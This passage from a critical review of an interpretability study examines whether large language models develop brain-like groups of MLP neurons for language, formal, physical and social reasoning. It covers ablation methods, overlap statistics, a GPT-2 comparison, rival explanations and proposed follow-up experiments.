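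Two code tasks among the 46 could be used to test whether the type of answer explains the overlap between arithmetic and code. In one, the model works out the number that a loop produces, and in the other it picks a word such as "apple" from a list. If arithmetic shares as many neurons with the list task as with the loop task, the type of answer is not the main reason for the overlap.

Format might also contribute to the overlap between physical tasks, and perhaps to their relatively high overlap with other domains. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, with two solved examples before the question, and three of the social tasks use a similar one.

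### The comparison with GPT-2

If the groups came only from the data, they should also appear in a model that can't solve the problems. Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. It got both versions of a problem right 77% of the time in language, but only 3% of the time in formal reasoning, 5% in physical reasoning and 9% in social reasoning. Its three reasoning scores were below the 25% expected from guessing because it usually preferred the same answer to both versions.

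Overlap in GPT-2 was still 2.67 times higher within domains than between them, mostly because of language, the only domain it could handle. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57 and the effect was borderline statistically significant. Han and colleagues conclude that the modular organisation depends on the model's ability to do the tasks.

The result is evidence against the idea that any model would show the same groups on these prompts. It does less to rule out an effect of the answers, because a model that doesn't respond to the difference between two versions of a prompt has few neurons that push it from one answer to the other. The lists were also very short. The top 0.1% of GPT-2 small's 36,864 MLP neurons is about 37, so adding or removing one shared neuron noticeably changes the overlap. Earlier training checkpoints of a large model would make a better comparison, since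 the number of neurons would stay the same while the model learned the tasks.

### What the paired inputs leave out

Attribution patching misses neurons that have the same activation on both versions of a problem, so the results depend on what the researchers changed between the versions. They changed different things in different tasks.

In one logic task, the prompt states that proud farmers are smart, that smart farmers are bold and that farmers are proud. It then asks which of two conclusions is right. The alternative version asks which is wrong. Both versions require the model to infer that farmers are bold, so neurons that make this inference could have the same activations in both and be left off the list. The neurons that do rank highly may instead respond to "right" and "wrong" and switch between the options. Three of the four logic tasks have this design. Two of the physical tasks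 are similar. One of them asks whether a bottle or a brick is easier to stack, and its alternative version asks which is harder.

The other seven physical tasks have the opposite weakness, because the whole scene changes between versions. For example, a torch shines on charcoal in one version and on a steel knife in the other. The neurons that distinguish the two versions could represent any difference between charcoal and steel, including whether each absorbs light.

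In the language tasks, both versions are normal sentences of the same length. Neurons that recognise words or combine them into phrases may respond alike to both, so the method mainly finds neurons that handle a particular grammatical choice. AlKhamissi and colleagues compare sentences with nonsense, which finds a much broader set. This probably helps explain why ablating their set left models unable to read, while ablating the narrower set lowered scores on reasoning tasks by less than half a point.

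The effect of an ablation also depends on the type of unit. Zeroing a number in the residual stream erases everything earlier layers added to it, while ablating an MLP neuron removes only that neuron's contribution.

Han and colleagues found language neurons in both early and later layers, and suggest that the model parses its input first and then passes the result to reasoning systems. If the ablated neurons did the parsing, reasoning should have suffered, but it survived. This suggests that those neurons do something narrower, or that the ablation hardly changed their activations, since a neuron for grammatical number would have nearly the same activation on "86 + 15" and "86 + 16".

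### Do small losses mean independence?

Mean and zero ablation avoid that particular problem. Han and colleagues tried both in Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell shows the loss on other tasks in the same domain, followed by the loss on other domains' tasks, in points:

| Source of the neurons | Counterfactual | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
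| Physical | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The losses are larger within domains than across them in every cell, but under mean ablation, other tasks in the same domain lose less than two points for physical and social reasoning. The small losses in other domains are therefore much weaker evidence that domains use different neurons. Either the rest of the model can take over, or each task depends on neurons that other tasks in its domain don't need. The study left out the losses on the task used to choose the neurons, which would help distinguish these explanations.

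The 3.0% overlap between domains is also well above chance. Each task's list contains 1,311 of Mistral-Small-24B's 1,310,720 MLP neurons, and two random lists of that size would share about one. At the model's average overlap of 3.2%, two tasks from different domains share about 81 neurons. Two tasks from the same domain share about 262, at an average overlap of 11.1%. The domains clearly aren't using unrelated sets of neurons, though some of the 81 may matter for almost any prompt.

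The distinction between domains fades as the lists get longer. For the top 5% of neurons, overlap across the six models was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them. Random lists of this size would overlap by about 2.6%, so chance explains only part of this. Ablating longer lists also did more damage to other domains, as the earlier comparison of region sizes showed. The strongest neurons for a task are therefore fairly specific to its domain, but many of the weaker ones are not.

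Averages can also hide exceptions. A mean loss of 2.5 points over 1,490 pairs of tasks from different domains could mean that every pair lost 2.5 points, or that one pair in ten lost 25 and the rest lost nothing. In the second case, some tasks in different domains would depend heavily on the same neurons. The statistical tests compared losses within domains to losses between domains, but did not show that the losses between domains are small enough to ignore.

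Han and colleagues give one example of a double dissociation in free text. They asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set the top 5% of language neurons to zero, the model's answer had grammatical errors but the physics was right. The physics was wrong and the grammar fine when they instead zeroed the top 5% of physical-reasoning neurons. This helps illustrate what the ablations do, but it is a single question, and they chose the 5% size to make the effects visible.

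### How human is the organisation?

Han and colleagues conclude that language models develop "the same modular organization that characterizes the human brain", but their experiments include no brain recordings. They assigned each task to a brain network based on general knowledge of that network, and they say that many of the tasks have not been tested against neural responses. The clustering therefore compares the models with a neuroscience-based classification of tasks. Scanning people while they do the same 46 tasks would allow a direct comparison of the patterns of overlap in models and brains.

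The match between formal-reasoning neurons and the brain's multiple-demand network is the least certain. That network supports many kinds of demanding tasks, including spatial and verbal ones, so a model's equivalent should also matter for difficult physical and social problems. But ablating the formal-reasoning neurons mostly left performance in the other domains intact. Neurons specific to arithmetic, logic and code look less like the multiple-demand network than the label implies. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared hard problems with easy ones, which is closer to how neuroscientists define the network, but this gave a consistent result in only three models.

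The models also lack the brain's spatial separation between domains. Different neurons served different domains, but the neurons for all four were concentrated in the same middle and late layers. The models' resemblance to the brain lies in which tasks are grouped together.

### Why would the domains separate?

One explanation for specialisation in brains is that active neurons use a lot of energy, so using only a few for each task saves energy. A language model has no such need to save energy, and its training objective does not penalise the number of active neurons. Han and colleagues infer that specialisation does not require pressure to save energy, although this pressure may still contribute in brains.

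Interference is a proposed explanation for why a language model would use different neurons for different kinds of reasoning. To predict the next word of a detective novel, a model might have to narrow down the suspects, guess at their motives, and judge whether a bullet could have come through a window. If the same neurons carried all this information at once, the signals could corrupt each other. Interference can also occur in training, when a change to the weights that improves one ability damages another. Using separate neurons reduces both problems.

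Separate directions would also keep the signals apart, so interference alone doesn't explain why the separation appears in individual neurons. One possible reason, based on the detective novel example, is that the activation function can mix signals that are present at the same time.

The study doesn't test the explanation, and there are at least three rivals:

- **Different inputs.** Csordás and colleagues' networks learned the same addition twice simply because the numbers arrived through different inputs. Arithmetic and emotions involve different words, which could lead to different neurons without any conflict between them.
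- **Human text.** Han and colleagues compare their result to wings evolving separately in bats and birds. But language models learn from text that people wrote, so the models' divisions may partly copy the way people divide subjects in writing.
- **Penalties on weights.** Developers commonly train language models with weight decay, which shrinks weights and could weaken links between domains. The sparsity experiments described earlier suggest that this kind of penalty has a modest effect.

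One could train small models on the same problems, either mixed within each document or kept in separate documents. If interference between simultaneous signals drives specialisation, models trained on the mixed documents should specialise more. If different inputs are enough to cause specialisation, the domains should separate about as well in both cases.

### Shared components, separate neurons

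Han and colleagues' domains look fairly separate, whereas Li and Subramani found that ablating a task's own components did hardly more damage than ablating another task's. The studies differ in several ways:

| | Han and colleagues | Li and Subramani |
|---|---|---|
| Parts ablated | MLP neurons | Attention heads and MLP blocks, or MLP neurons |
| Models | 24 to 123 billion parameters | 2 to 4 billion |
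| Tasks | 46 in four domains | Six |
| Choice of region | Top 0.1%, scores summed over examples | Top 10% for each example, kept if in at least half of them |
| Main replacement value | Activation on the paired input | Zero |
| Losses compared | Same domain and other domains | Own circuit and other tasks' circuits |

The results most likely differ because the studies looked at parts of different sizes. Li and Subramani's neuron circuits were task-specific in the same models and on the same tasks where whole components were not. Han and colleagues' finding that all four domains use the same layers fits this explanation well, because a single MLP block in those layers would contain neurons for several domains.

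The replacement value is a less likely cause, since each team repeated its tests with another value and found the same pattern. Model size is harder to rule out, because neither study tested whether whole components become more specific in large models. Han and colleagues also left out attention heads, so the domains they studied could share most of those heads.

The two studies also treat individual examples differently. Li and Subramani found that examples of the same task rely mostly on different neurons. Han and colleagues sum scores over examples to get one list of neurons for each task, which loses that variation. A domain's neurons might therefore be a pool from which each problem uses a few, rather than a module that works as a whole.

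A decisive experiment would ablate heads, MLP blocks and neurons in the same large model, using all 46 tasks and the same replacement values. Researchers could make the ablations comparable by matching how much they harm prediction of ordinary text. If the size of the ablated parts explains the disagreement, ablating blocks should harm all four domains about equally, while ablating neurons should still harm mainly one. If large models are organised differently, ablating a block should also harm mainly one domain.

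The prompts should also hold the content fixed, as Mohapatra and Bassett did with their graphs. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, they kept the stated facts the same but changed the question from whether a path ran from A through B to C to whether A linked directly to C, and one head's influence on a later head more than doubled. A similar test of reasoning could tell a short story in which someone drops a friend's only two glass vases, then ask how the friend feels, whether the vases break, or how many the friend has left. Neurons that respond only to the story's subject matter would be active in all three tasks. If the model still used different neurons for the three questions, and each set remained necessary when the answers were all "yes" or "no", neither vocabulary nor answer type could explain the difference.
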